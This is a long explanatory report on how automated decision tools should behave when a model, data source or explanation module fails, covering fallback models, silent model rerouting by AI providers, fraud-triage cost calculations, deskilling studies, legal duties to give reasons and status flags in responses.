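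The number of fallback models a team might need grows quickly with the number of input groups. If each of *N* groups can be present or absent, there are 2^*N* combinations. The main model handles the combination with every group, and the one with none leaves nothing to calculate from, so at most 2^*N* − 2 need a fallback model. Polleti and colleagues give the maximum as *N*!, the number of orders in which *N* groups can be arranged. Both formulas give six for the three groups in their example, but for five groups the correct number is 30, not 120, and for ten it is 1,022, not 3,628,800.

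The correction matters because a large team can manage 30 models. Many teams could make do with fewer. If a model that uses only group C performs as well as one that uses B and C, the team can keep just the first and use it whether or not B is available. At minimum, *N* models that each use a different group cover every case in which at least one group is still available.

A fallback model also needs its own calibration and a check on its threshold. A weaker model separates cases less well, so its calibrated scores tend to stay close to the average. If its highest score is 0.20, a referral threshold of 0.25 sends nobody to a reviewer, even though the model still ranks cases usefully. The team could instead choose a threshold that keeps the number of referrals steady. Any explanations the tool shows also have to describe the model that produced the score.

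### Fixed rules

A rule such as "refer any request whose bank account appears on two or more other claims" can replace a model entirely. It still needs the account data, someone to keep it current, and an estimate of how many cases it will catch. In the earlier example, 7% of claimants shared an account with one other claim and 3% with two. A rule that referred everyone with a shared account would send 1,000 of 10,000 requests to reviewers, who usually handle 780. A rule that referred only those who shared an account with two other claims would send 300.

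Staff can understand such a rule at once and notice when its output is odd, but it covers only the cases its author thought of. Bayizere's keyword matcher missed most urgent messages for this reason, and its confident output hid the gaps.

Some developers now write routing rules as instructions to a language model instead of ordinary code, and this is riskier than it looks. *Lost in the Fallback* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested small models that choose one option from a list, such as which department should receive a request. The list had fifteen regular options and a catch-all for everything else, which a developer might use to hand a case to a person.

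One of the models correctly classified 329 of 500 questions in a separate test. On those questions, it chose correctly 97.9% of the time when the right category had its own option, but only 23.1% when the category belonged in the catch-all. The instructions in these tests defined the catch-all as whatever the regular options did not cover. Another model, JevK5, picked the catch-all in only 14.8% of such cases, even when the researchers told it the right category. A model called Kev, however, got more than 98% of banking queries right when it received only the category.

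The remedy is to have the model name the category and ordinary code look up where that category goes, so the model can't misapply the rule. On the 500 questions, this raised the share the first model handled correctly under both arrangements from 21.0% to 65.8%. The remaining errors came from misclassification.

### When a language-model service answers with a different model

Tools that use a language model to write explanations usually call one that another company runs. If the customer's chosen model is overloaded or failing, or a safety filter blocks the request, that company may answer with a different model, even if the customer has not designed a substitute.

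In February 2026, OpenAI began rerouting some requests made to its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors send requests that look like risky cybersecurity work to the less capable GPT-5.2. At first, only a test version of one program showed users a notice when this happened, and OpenAI promised to add notices to its other programs within days.

In a forum post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), one user describes noticing on 12 February that the model had become slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging and found a response marked as completed, with no error and no sign of the substitution except the model's name, GPT-5.2. This is a single anonymous report, but it fits OpenAI's description.

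After complaints, Anthropic changed how its Claude Fable 5 model handles requests about developing advanced language models. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that the company apologized in June for applying safeguards that users could not see. Anthropic said these requests would from then on switch visibly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as requests about cybersecurity and biology already did.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the app now notifies users when it switches models and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Users can also turn switching off, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation.

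By contrast, developers who call the model from their own software receive no substitute unless they set one up. According to a developer guide from Anthropic, a blocked request returns the code 200, which normally means success, with a stop reason of "refusal". A decision tool that checks only the code would treat the refusal as a finished explanation.

The filters examine files and search results as well as what the user typed, so a toxicology report in a patient's record could conceivably trigger one. If it did, patients with such reports would regularly get a different model or no explanation, while the screen looked normal for other patients.

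Outages lead to rerouting too. On 20 July 2026, GitHub, a platform for software developers, was getting intermittent errors from the company that supplies it with GPT-5.3 Codex. GitHub automatically rerouted traffic and advised users to choose another model (GitHub, 2026). It announced the rerouting on its status page, which informs only the people who look at it.

The AI search company Perplexity faced suspicions that it had quietly given paying users weaker models to save money. According to the vendor blog remio, chief executive Aravind Srinivas blamed a bug, but also confirmed that Perplexity uses fallback models during peak demand or when the chosen model returns an error.

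A decision tool can check the model name in every response and record any unexpected name in the status flag. This would have worked for the OpenAI user, whose log contained the name.

### Amazon's case against fallback

Gabrielson uses "fallback" only for a different mechanism meant to achieve the same result, such as a simpler model, and not for a retry or a second copy. He writes that Amazon almost never uses fallback, and his main example is an outage from around 2001.

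Amazon's website had begun to show how quickly each product could ship. This information came from a supply chain database that could not handle the site's traffic, partly because some pages listed 25 products or more. Amazon therefore put a cache on every web server. If a server's cache failed, the server queried the database directly.

The fallback worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, and every web server queried the database at once. The database locked up, and the entire site stopped loading because the web servers were all waiting for it. Amazon's warehouses worldwide depended on the same database, so they stopped too. Without the fallback, customers would have seen product pages with no shipping speeds.

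Suppose the caches normally answered 95% of lookups, leaving 5% for the database. One broken cache among hundreds would barely have increased the database's load, so a test with one broken cache would have passed, which would explain why nobody saw the problem coming. When all the caches broke, the database would have received 20 times its usual load.

Gabrielson concludes from such failures that because a fallback seldom runs, its bugs stay hidden until an outage exposes them, by which time its programmers may have forgotten how it works. The fallback can also fail, and it can spread the damage to systems that were working. Gabrielson also asks why a fallback that is good enough to rely on in a crisis isn't used all the time. Amazon prefers to spend the effort on making the main service more reliable.

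His article draws on experience rather than statistics, and engineers are more likely to remember and write about fallbacks that caused outages than ones that worked. Some organizations also can't use his preferred solution. Amazon can buy or build a better database, but Trustly cannot make a bank's connection more reliable, and a welfare agency may have no control over another department's records.

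In its guidance on graceful degradation, AWS tells developers to keep a system's core function going when a dependency fails, using slightly old data, alternative data or no data. But on the same page, it advises teams to generally avoid fallback strategies.

The two positions are compatible when the tool leaves out the broken part. A product page without shipping speeds is graceful degradation, and so is a score with a notice that the explanation is missing. Neither requires a second method of calculation. The positions are harder to reconcile when the tool substitutes other data, because a default value or a weaker model is a fallback by Gabrielson's definition. AWS narrows the difference by asking for tested failure paths that are much simpler than the normal ones. Gabrielson accepts a fallback where it is essential, provided that it runs in production as often as possible.

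By that standard, Trustly's layers differ widely. Trustly connects to so many banks that some are probably down on any given day, so the models for missing bank data should get regular use. The built-in model handles less than 0.00001% of Trustly's volume, or fewer than one payment in ten million. Polleti and colleagues mention this to show how little its poor accuracy matters. But it also means that the model has had almost no use, and in a total outage it would suddenly have to handle every payment.

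Gabrielson suggests choosing at random between the main system's answer and the fallback's, so that both are always in use. That suits two equally good databases, but if the fallback is a weaker fraud model, using it routinely would miss more fraud every day. A team could instead run both models on every case and act only on the main model's score. This would test the weaker model but not the switch to it, which the team would still need to rehearse.

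Amazon's remedy is also limited in decision tools. A website can leave out a shipping speed, but if a fraud tool leaves out the score, somebody still has to decide what happens to the payment.

### A reviewer without the tool

A person can take over if they can reach the case file by another route and have the authority to decide, written guidance and enough time, which is usually the first of these to run out.

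The earlier example had 10,000 requests, of which the tool flagged 780. Spread over 20 working days, that makes 500 requests and 39 referrals a day. Suppose five reviewers handle ten cases each, or 50 a day, so they can take 11 more than usual. If the scoring service fails and all 500 requests go to them, they will be 450 cases behind by the end of the first day.

| Length of outage | Requests still waiting when it ends | Working days to clear them by hand | Working days if the tool scores them once it is back |
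|---|---|---|---|
| First hour of the day | 56 | 5 | None (same day) |
| One day | 450 | 41 | 3 |
| One week | 2,250 | 205 | 16 |

The backlog from a one-day outage takes about two months to clear, because the reviewers can handle only 11 extra requests a day. Reviewing everything without delay would take 50 people instead of five. The figures in the last column are much lower because the tool refers only 7.8% of the waiting requests to reviewers and pays the rest. That column assumes that claimants can wait for the service to return, which may not be true of someone who needs money for food. The whole table assumes that reviewers work as quickly without the tool as with it.

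They may also have become worse at the job. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor looks. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centers that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centers did some later examinations with AI and some without, and the study looked only at those without.

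Nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 unassisted examinations in the three months after. The drop was 6.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

The later group of patients included a higher proportion of men, who have more adenomas, so this difference should have raised the detection rate. Zhou is more concerned about unmeasured differences between the groups and about the time doctors spent looking, which the study did not report. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

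In one of several letters about the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have moved their attention to other parts of the task, and that this is harmful only if nobody maintains the skills needed when the AI is absent. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate records of performance with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues reply that their own study offers hypotheses rather than definitive conclusions.

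A Norwegian trial later tested the idea differently. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
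|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval excludes a decline as large as the Polish one, but not a smaller one. These doctors had found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it.

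Pedersen and colleagues suggest another reason for the different results. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Any loss of skill might therefore fade once people are used to working without the AI. An outage looks more like the Polish situation, because reviewers were using the tool until it failed and expect it back soon, so the reassuring Norwegian result may not apply to them.

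In *Reply to Henry and East*, a third group reports that detection in its own long-term study held up without AI, but urges caution. Pedersen and colleagues point out that this study ran for three years, long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons.

Even if benefit reviewers lost as much skill as the Polish doctors seemed to, the loss would matter less than the unopened requests in the queue. The 500 requests on the day of the outage include about 20 frauds. Reviewers who open 50 requests at random will see about two of them. If their detection rate fell by a fifth, as it did in Poland, they would miss fewer than one extra fraud every two days, while about 18 frauds a day would be in unopened files. Loss of skill is a greater danger in work such as colonoscopy, where a person examines every case whether or not the tool is working.

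## When to stop, when to continue and when to hand over

Reviewers who take over a failed tool's work soon fall behind, while a weaker substitute keeps up but makes more mistakes. To choose between them, a team has to measure mistakes and delay in the same unit. One way is to estimate the expected loss per case, the average harm that an option causes over many cases:

expected loss = (chance of a miss × its cost) + (chance of a false alarm × its cost) + cost of delay or extra review

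In a fraud tool, a miss is a fraudulent request that gets through, and a false alarm is an honest request that the tool flags. The costs can be in pounds or any other unit, because only their ratios affect the choice.

### A worked example

In the earlier examples, fraud makes up 4% of requests, and the tool catches 75% of it and wrongly flags 5% of honest requests. We assume that a missed fraud does 100 units of harm and a false alarm does 10, with the 10 covering the reviewer's time and the claimant's wait.

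The tool misses a fraud in 1% of requests (4% × 25%), which costs 1.00 per request on average. It raises a false alarm in 4.8% of requests (96% × 5%), which costs another 0.48. The expected loss is therefore 1.48 per request even when everything works.

Now suppose the scoring service fails, and the only fallback catches 60% of fraud and wrongly flags 8% of honest requests. The fallback's expected loss is 2.37 per request. If holding a request until the full tool returns adds 0.2 per hour to that tool's expected loss of 1.48, waiting is better than using the fallback when the repair takes less than about 4.4 hours.

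The table adds two other options. For manual review, staff working without a score are assumed to catch 80% of fraud, wrongly stop 3% of honest requests and spend time worth 0.5 on each request.

| Option | Misses | False alarms | Delay and review | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tool, working | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0 | 1.48 |
| Hold for four hours, then use the full tool | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 2.28 |
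| Fallback | 1.60 | 0.77 | 0 | 2.37 |
| Staff review every request at once | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 1.59 |
| Staff review every request after a day in the queue | 0.80 | 0.29 | 5.30 | 6.39 |
| Silent score of 0 | 4.00 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |

Immediate manual review is the best option during an outage, but it loses its advantage over the fallback once a request has waited about 3.9 hours. The office in the previous section could rarely review requests that quickly. Its reviewers can open 50 requests a day, and the fallback alone would flag about 50 of the day's 500, leaving them no time for others. That office therefore has to choose between waiting and the fallback.

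### When nobody knows how long the repair will take

The 4.4-hour limit runs from the moment each request arrives. If the team knows an outage will last ten hours, it should use the fallback for requests that arrive in the first 5.6 hours and hold the rest until the service returns.

Teams rarely know this, but they may have records of earlier outages. Suppose nine outages in ten last one hour and the tenth lasts 20 hours. For a request that arrives at the start of an outage, the options compare as follows:

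- Using the fallback immediately costs 2.37.
- Waiting however long the repair takes costs 2.06, because the average outage lasts 2.9 hours.
- Waiting one hour and then switching to the fallback costs 1.77.

The third option is best because an outage that has lasted more than an hour is certain to be a long one. If the time already spent waiting did not help predict the time remaining, delaying the switch would have no benefit, and the team should either switch at once or wait for the service to return.

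When the service returns, it scores all the held requests within minutes and sends the flagged ones to reviewers together. The team should count the wait for review as part of the delay, and so set a shorter limit on holding requests than it would if it counted only the repair time.

### When the answer changes

The fallback is the best immediate automatic response only for a certain range of costs. In the table below, a false alarm still costs 10, an hour's delay costs 0.2, and only the cost of a miss varies. "Block" means the tool treats every request as fraudulent.

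| Cost of a miss | Pay every request | Fallback | Block every request | Wait instead if the repair takes less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | **1.00** | 1.17 | 9.60 | 1.4 hours |
| 100 | 4.00 | **2.37** | 9.60 | 4.4 hours |
| 700 | 28.00 | 11.97 | **9.60** | 10.6 hours |

When a miss costs 25, the fallback prevents an average of 0.60 in fraud losses per request but adds 0.77 in false-alarm costs, so it is worse than no check. With these accuracy figures, paying everyone is better than using the fallback if a miss costs less than 3.2 times as much as a false alarm, and blocking everyone is better if a miss costs more than about 55 times as much.

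The loss from delay matters just as much. If an hour's delay causes a loss of 2 instead of 0.2, waiting is better than using the fallback only if the repair takes less than 27 minutes.

The team can estimate the error rates by running the fallback on past cases, but estimating the losses and harm from those errors is partly a matter of judgement. DWP's average advance is about £570. If the department loses all of it when it misses a fraud, and the invented error rates apply, the fallback is better than paying everyone only if a wrongful hold does less than about £178 of harm, including harm to a claimant who can't buy food while the request waits. People will disagree about the amount of harm, but they can discuss whether it is above or below £178.

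### What the rule leaves out

An average treats a hundred small losses as equal to one loss a hundred times as large, even if the small ones can be put right, like a department's delayed advances, and the large one can't, like a death in a hospital. For decisions with irreversible outcomes, a team could first exclude any option that makes such an outcome much more likely, then use expected loss to choose among the rest. This does not always favor holding the case, because a delayed payment can also lead to an irreversible eviction.

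The rule also doesn't account for who bears the loss. The fallback in the example wrongly flags 8% of honest claimants. The average would be the same if the fallback wrongly flagged 35% of the tenth with the longest files and 5% of the rest. The expected loss is 2.37 in both cases, but in the second the burden falls more heavily on one group. The team needs to calculate error rates for each group before it accepts a fallback.

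An attacker who can make the scoring service fail can choose to apply during an outage, which breaks the calculation's assumption that cases during an outage resemble cases at other times. A fraudster might submit a claim with so many attached records that the lookup times out, or flood the service with requests and then send the fraudulent claims. If fraud rises to 40% of the affected requests, the fallback's expected loss is 16.48, compared with 6.00 for blocking every request. With the original costs, blocking becomes better than the fallback once fraud exceeds about 19%.

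If an attacker causes the outage, a tool that fails open also rewards the attack. Failures that outsiders can cause therefore need stricter defaults than failures like a broken disk. When the tool can't distinguish the two, it could limit the number or value of requests it lets through during an outage.

### Choosing separate defaults for the explanation and the score

If only the explanation is missing, the expected loss probably changes little. Suppose reviewers without explanations catch one percentage point less of the fraud and wrongly stop one percentage point more of the honest requests. Experiments on explanations suggest effects of roughly this size. The expected loss would then rise from 1.48 to 1.62, so waiting would be worthwhile only if the explanation module returned within about 41 minutes. The effect could be larger for reviewers who are used to having explanations.

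Losing the score usually does more harm than losing the explanation, so it needs its own default. The table below lists suggested defaults for four types of decision. They are based on the reasoning in this section rather than on trials, and all of them depend on the screen showing what is missing.

| Decision | Explanation lost, score working | Score lost |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage | Continue, since staff can examine the patient | Hand over to staff at once; don't wait for the repair |
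| Credit refusal | Continue approvals; hold refusals until a person or the repaired module can give accurate reasons | Hold applications briefly, then have a person assess them; never refuse because of a substituted score |
| Fraud hold on a payment | Continue, but have the reviewer read the whole file before stopping a payment | Pay small, urgent amounts or use a tested fallback; hold large ones up to a fixed time limit, then hand them to a person |
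| Low-stakes ranking, such as the order of non-urgent mail | Continue without the explanation | Continue in order of arrival |

Triage and credit differ mainly in how much harm a delay can do. A patient's condition can worsen within minutes, so triage can't wait for even a short repair. A loan applicant can usually wait a few hours, but a wrongful refusal may make them lose a home or go to a more expensive lender. Staff need a way to take urgent applications out of the queue, for example when an applicant is about to lose a house purchase.

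Fraud holds need one default for small payments and another for large ones, because the harm from a missed fraud grows with the size of the payment much more than the harm from a false alarm does. Holds also need a fixed time limit, because a hold without one becomes a refusal that nobody decided on.

If the tool that ranks non-urgent mail breaks, stopping would do more harm than continuing with a poor order. But a ranking is low-stakes only if staff eventually read everything on the list. If they read the first 50 items each day and delete the rest, the ranking determines who gets an answer, and the team should treat it like the other three.

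### KinyaMed: a triage service that refuses to guess

Bayizere's triage tool, KinyaMed, follows the table's default for a lost triage score. It tells staff to triage by hand when it has no model, or when the model cannot classify a message or takes too long. According to Bayizere, it then writes nothing to the database, so there is no symptom report, urgency level or place in the queue.

Bayizere rejects keeping the tool's old keyword matcher because "nobody triages a patient the system has already triaged". The matcher's label would replace an examination that staff might otherwise have carried out. One might use the expected-loss rule to argue that catching a few critical cases is better than catching none, but the right comparison is between the matcher and a nurse who knows that there is no label.

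The system handles low confidence differently from a broken service. When the model abstains from classifying a message, or its confidence falls below the threshold for human review, the case enters the queue behind critical cases but ahead of urgent and routine ones. Bayizere reasons that the system has no information about such a case, so putting it last would treat a lack of evidence as evidence of safety.

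The design also includes a set of fixed rules that run before the model and can only raise a patient's urgency. To catch programming mistakes, the database rejects any entry in which a rule has lowered the urgency. The list of rules is currently empty because no clinician has approved any terms for it.

Writing nothing to the database keeps false urgency levels out of the records, but it also leaves no trace of the patient's message in the queue. If the error appears on a screen that nobody is watching, staff may never learn that the patient wrote. A safer version might save the message, flag it as untriaged and place it near the top of the queue. That would fail if the database were down, so the error message would still be necessary.

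KinyaMed is a useful design example, but it has had no patients so far, so it is not evidence that failing closed leads to better care. Bayizere also did not consult clinicians about how patients present. The design relies on staff being available to triage by hand, and a health center with a full waiting room may not have them.

### The best case for continuing and for stopping

The best argument for continuing is that people still need decisions while the tool is down. Without scores, the office in the example leaves about 18 frauds a day in unopened files, and hundreds of honest claimants wait. A fallback that catches 60% of fraud would be much better. Teams may underrate the harm of stopping because the tool's error statistics include wrong decisions but not people who gave up waiting.

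Continuing also makes sense when the missing part contributes little. A tool with ten groups of inputs should not stop because the least useful one is unavailable. If it stopped for every minor fault, staff would learn to work around it, perhaps by copying scores into a spreadsheet where nobody could check them.

The argument for stopping is strongest when the team doesn't know how the degraded tool performs. The 2.37 in the example is precise only because the error rates are invented. An untested fallback may do far worse, and it may make thousands of decisions before the team finds out. The harm from waiting is easier to predict, because the team can count the cases in the queue and see how long they have been there.

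Stopping may also shorten the outage, because people tend to repair visible faults sooner, as they did with the alerts in the Boston hospital. The rule does not include this effect because it treats the repair time as fixed. Suppose a tool that handles 500 requests a day switches silently to the fallback and nobody notices for 30 days. The extra loss is about 13,300. If the tool had stopped instead and the team had repaired it within a day, the loss from the delay would have been at most 2,400.

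That comparison is a stronger argument against failing silently than against continuing. A tool that uses the fallback and immediately alerts the people who can repair it may get most of the benefits of both continuing and stopping. But the alert has to reach someone who feels pressure to act, and people feel less pressure when the tool is still producing decisions than when it has stopped.

The better choice depends mostly on whether the team has measured how well the fallback works and whether people can safely wait. If the team has measured the fallback and people can't wait, the tool should continue. If the team has no measurements and people can wait, the tool should stop. If the fallback is untested and people can't wait, a person should take over, starting with the most urgent cases, and the team has to accept that some of the others will go badly.

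### Where the law requires reasons

When the person affected has a legal right to reasons, expected loss is not enough to decide whether to stop, continue or hand over. This matters most when the explanation module fails, because the score may still be good enough to act on.

The EU's AI Act places duties on high-risk AI systems, many of which are listed in its Annex III. The list includes tools for assessing creditworthiness, eligibility for public benefits and how urgently emergency patients need care, according to *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry. The credit entry excludes tools that detect financial fraud.

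Three articles bear on a broken decision tool:

- Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to detect malfunctions, interpret the output, disregard it, and stop the system in a safe state.
- Article 15 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways of achieving this.
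- Article 86 gives a person affected by certain decisions the right to an explanation from the organization that used the system.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the start dates for Articles 14 and 15. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. A system in use before the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

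The same delay applies to a duty that directly concerns dependencies. The provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, service or component for it must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless they supply general-purpose AI models.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives affected people the right to an explanation of adverse decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The explanation must clearly and meaningfully describe the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

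Article 86's start date is 2 August 2026, which the Digital Omnibus did not change. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the same date for the Act's general application, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk start in December 2027. It is therefore uncertain whether anyone can use the right yet. The right may already cover any system listed in Annex III, or it may cover none until the classification rules apply, because no system is legally high-risk before then. The exemption for systems already in use supports the second reading, because it limits the whole regulation and not only Articles 14 and 15.

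Even once the right applies, its scope will be open to dispute. The Act's introductory text refers to decisions based predominantly on the system's output. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue for a broader reading that covers any use that could substantially influence the result. They also argue that an organization cannot avoid the duty by claiming it used a high-risk system only for a minor task.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018, so lenders and agencies have obligations even before the AI Act applies. Article 22 restricts decisions made solely by automated means, and Article 15 entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions. An organization normally has one month to answer a request for that information.

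A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR when a human reviews it. Wendehorst and Dorffner explain that it falls outside only if the reviewer has the training and authority to depart from the automated proposal. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender's choice depends heavily on it.

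In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the Court addressed what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Showing how different personal data would have changed the result could be acceptable. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

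In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to notify applicants of a refusal, generally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary requires the reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. These duties apply whether a person or a model made the decision.

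In a 2022 circular, the CFPB stated that a lender could not use the complexity of its algorithm as an excuse. The agency has since withdrawn much of its guidance, but the duty comes from the Act and the regulation. When a refusal relies on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a separate notice. If the lender used a credit score, that notice must include the score and the key factors that lowered it.

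UK data protection law, not the EU's AI Act, governs DWP's decisions about UK claimants. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces that law, says in *What goes into an explanation?* that where a person is meaningfully involved in a decision, the organization should still explain how and why that person reached a judgement with the AI's help. It adds that an explanation may also need to cover the data used in the particular decision, the sources of that data, and the person to contact for a human review.

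### What these rules probably mean during an outage

None of these provisions specifies what a tool must do when its explanation module breaks. Article 15 comes closest, but it leaves the choice of backup open. What follows is inferred from the texts, and a court or regulator could disagree.

A short outage of the explanation service should not by itself put a lender in breach of the duty to give reasons. The deadlines are usually measured in weeks, so a lender could refuse an application today and calculate the reasons tomorrow. To give the right reasons, it has to keep the exact inputs and the version of the model that produced the score. A lender that can't keep both should hold refusals until the service is working again.

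Holding only the refusals fits US law, because the duty to give reasons arises mainly when a lender turns someone down or offers worse terms. It also limits the harm from delay, since most approved applicants can still get an answer. But the lender should check that staff do not start approving doubtful applications to keep the queue short.

When a lender refuses an applicant because of a fallback score, the reasons it gives need to be the ones behind that score. If a simpler model produced the score without bank data, a notice that cites bank data would be false. A silent default is worse because no model calculated the score. A lender that replaced a missing score with the lowest possible one could not truthfully name any fact about the applicant that led to the refusal. This is the clearest legal argument against silent defaults in credit decisions, and it holds however accurate the default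 turns out to be.

Handing the case to a person changes the duties but doesn't remove them. If an Austrian benefits officer decides from the file without any score, Article 86 probably doesn't apply, because the decision isn't based on a high-risk system's output. A US lender still owes the applicant specific reasons under Regulation B. In both cases, whoever decides should write down the reasons at the time, because no module can reconstruct them later.

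An outage could also bring a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Suppose a bank gives reviewers 20 minutes per application, but a long queue cuts that to one. A reviewer who approves every recommendation in a minute has the authority to disagree but no real opportunity to do so, and an applicant could argue that the decision had become automated in practice. A bank that plans to rely on human review during outages therefore needs to limit how many cases each reviewer takes, even if the queue grows.

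## How a tool should show that it is degraded

A reviewer can make up for missing reasons only if they know the reasons are missing, and a lender can hold refusals during an outage only if someone has noticed it. Most people learn of a fault from the screen, which can show only what the rest of the tool sends it.

### What each response should contain

Below is a sample response for the invented benefit request. The scoring service worked, but the explanation module did not reply.

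```
{
  "case": "A-1047",
  "scored_at": "10:43",
  "model_version": "fraud-7.2",
  "score": {
    "status": "complete",
    "value": 0.30,
    "scale": "calibrated"
  },
  "explanation": {
    "status": "missing",
    "reason": "no reply from explanation module within 2 seconds"
  },
  "bank_account_data": {
    "status": "complete",
    "age_hours": 11,
    "maximum_age_hours": 24
  }
}
```

Each part of the response has its own status flag, because a single "partial" flag would not distinguish a lost explanation from a lost score. The reason given shows whether the module failed to reply or found nothing worth listing.

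The `scale` field marks 0.30 as a calibrated score, so the threshold step can reject a raw 0.81 instead of treating it as a probability. The model version lets staff work out the missing reasons later, using the model that produced the score. The bank data are 11 hours old, which is normal for a nightly list. After 24 hours the flag would change to "stale".

If the score itself is missing, the response should omit the `value` field. Using a special number instead is risky. During Cloudflare's outage, a 0 that meant "not evaluated" matched some customers' rules for blocking bots.

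### How the flag gets lost

A response often passes through other programs before it reaches a screen. Suppose a queue service sorts cases by score. Its programmer needs only one number:

```
queue.add(case = response.case, score = response.score.value)
```

The screen then loads the case from the queue with a score of 0.30 and no explanation, and shows an empty box. The scoring service sent the correct flag, but it was lost afterwards, and no program reported an error. Losing the flag does more harm when the score is a substitute, because a default of 0.12 marked "substituted" then looks like an ordinary score of 0.12. If the programmer wrote the line that drops the flag before the flag existed, the line was correct at the time, and nobody may have looked at it since. Exporting scores to a spreadsheet can lose the flag in the same way.

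A stricter type prevents this. In programming, a type defines what a variable may contain. The type below has four forms, and none of them is a number on its own:

```
type Score =
    Complete(probability, model_version, data_age)
  | Stale(probability, model_version, data_age, reason)
  | Substituted(probability, method, reason)
  | Missing(reason)
```

If the queue's score field has this type, a program that tries to store a bare 0.30 won't compile. Code that uses a score also has to deal with each form:

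```
match score:
    Complete(p, ...)    -> refer if p is at least 0.25, otherwise pay
    Stale(p, ...)       -> score again, or refer
    Substituted(p, ...) -> apply the fallback's own threshold
    Missing(reason)     -> hold, then hand over
```

In languages such as Rust and Swift, the compiler rejects code that doesn't handle every form. The last form contains no number, so the routing step has nothing to compare with 0.25.

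A hurried programmer can still write "anything else -> pay", but colleagues can see that line and object to it. The type also protects only the code inside each program, because services send one another text, which a program can parse without checking the type. Each receiving service therefore has to rebuild the type and reject any message that contains a score without a status. The flag also covers only the failures that the tool detects. For example, the drug classification service in Boston would probably have marked its empty list as complete.

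### What the reviewer sees

One way for a tool to show that it is degraded is to withhold the score, which prevents reviewers from following a number that may be wrong. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), people judging conservation data did significantly better when they learned that the AI had deferred to them but did not see its prediction.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment that randomly assigned clinicians to see either all of an AI's predictions or only those that seemed likely to help, and compared both with decisions made without AI. Withholding predictions partly offset the harm that inaccurate ones did to treatment decisions. But clinicians who learned that the AI had abstained made significantly more false negative errors, which correspond to missed frauds in a benefits tool.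 If one missed fraud does as much harm as ten false alarms, as the previous section assumed, withholding predictions helps only if it prevents more than ten false alarms for every fraud it causes reviewers to miss.

In both experiments, the AI withheld predictions it was likely to get wrong, so the notice was also a sign that the case was hard for the AI. An outage usually has nothing to do with the case, so reviewers might respond differently to an outage notice. Withholding the score makes most sense when it is a substitute or has lost its calibration. It makes less sense when only the explanation is missing, because the score is still good and probably helps reviewers more than the explanation does.

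The screen can instead keep the score and mark it as unexplained, for example "30% (reasons unavailable)". The label warns the reviewer not to read the missing reasons as a finding. But a small label may not stop reviewers from relying on a prominent percentage. The nurses in the Ohio State experiment followed such a percentage even when the patient's data contradicted it.

One remedy is to stop recommending an action. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* describes an experiment in which 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches with ice forming on the aircraft. Nine had no decision aid, nine had a display that reported status, and nine had one that gave commands. Both displays helped when their information was accurate, but when it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid, and the loss was particularly large with commands. A screen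 that normally shows "30%: decline" could therefore show only "30%" while the explanation is missing.

When the explanation panel is empty, a plain statement there that the reasons are unavailable stops reviewers from assuming that nothing in the case stands out. Such a statement works best when only some of the reasons are missing, since reviewers seldom notice that one is absent. It takes up space and someone has to write it, but reviewers can read it in a few seconds.

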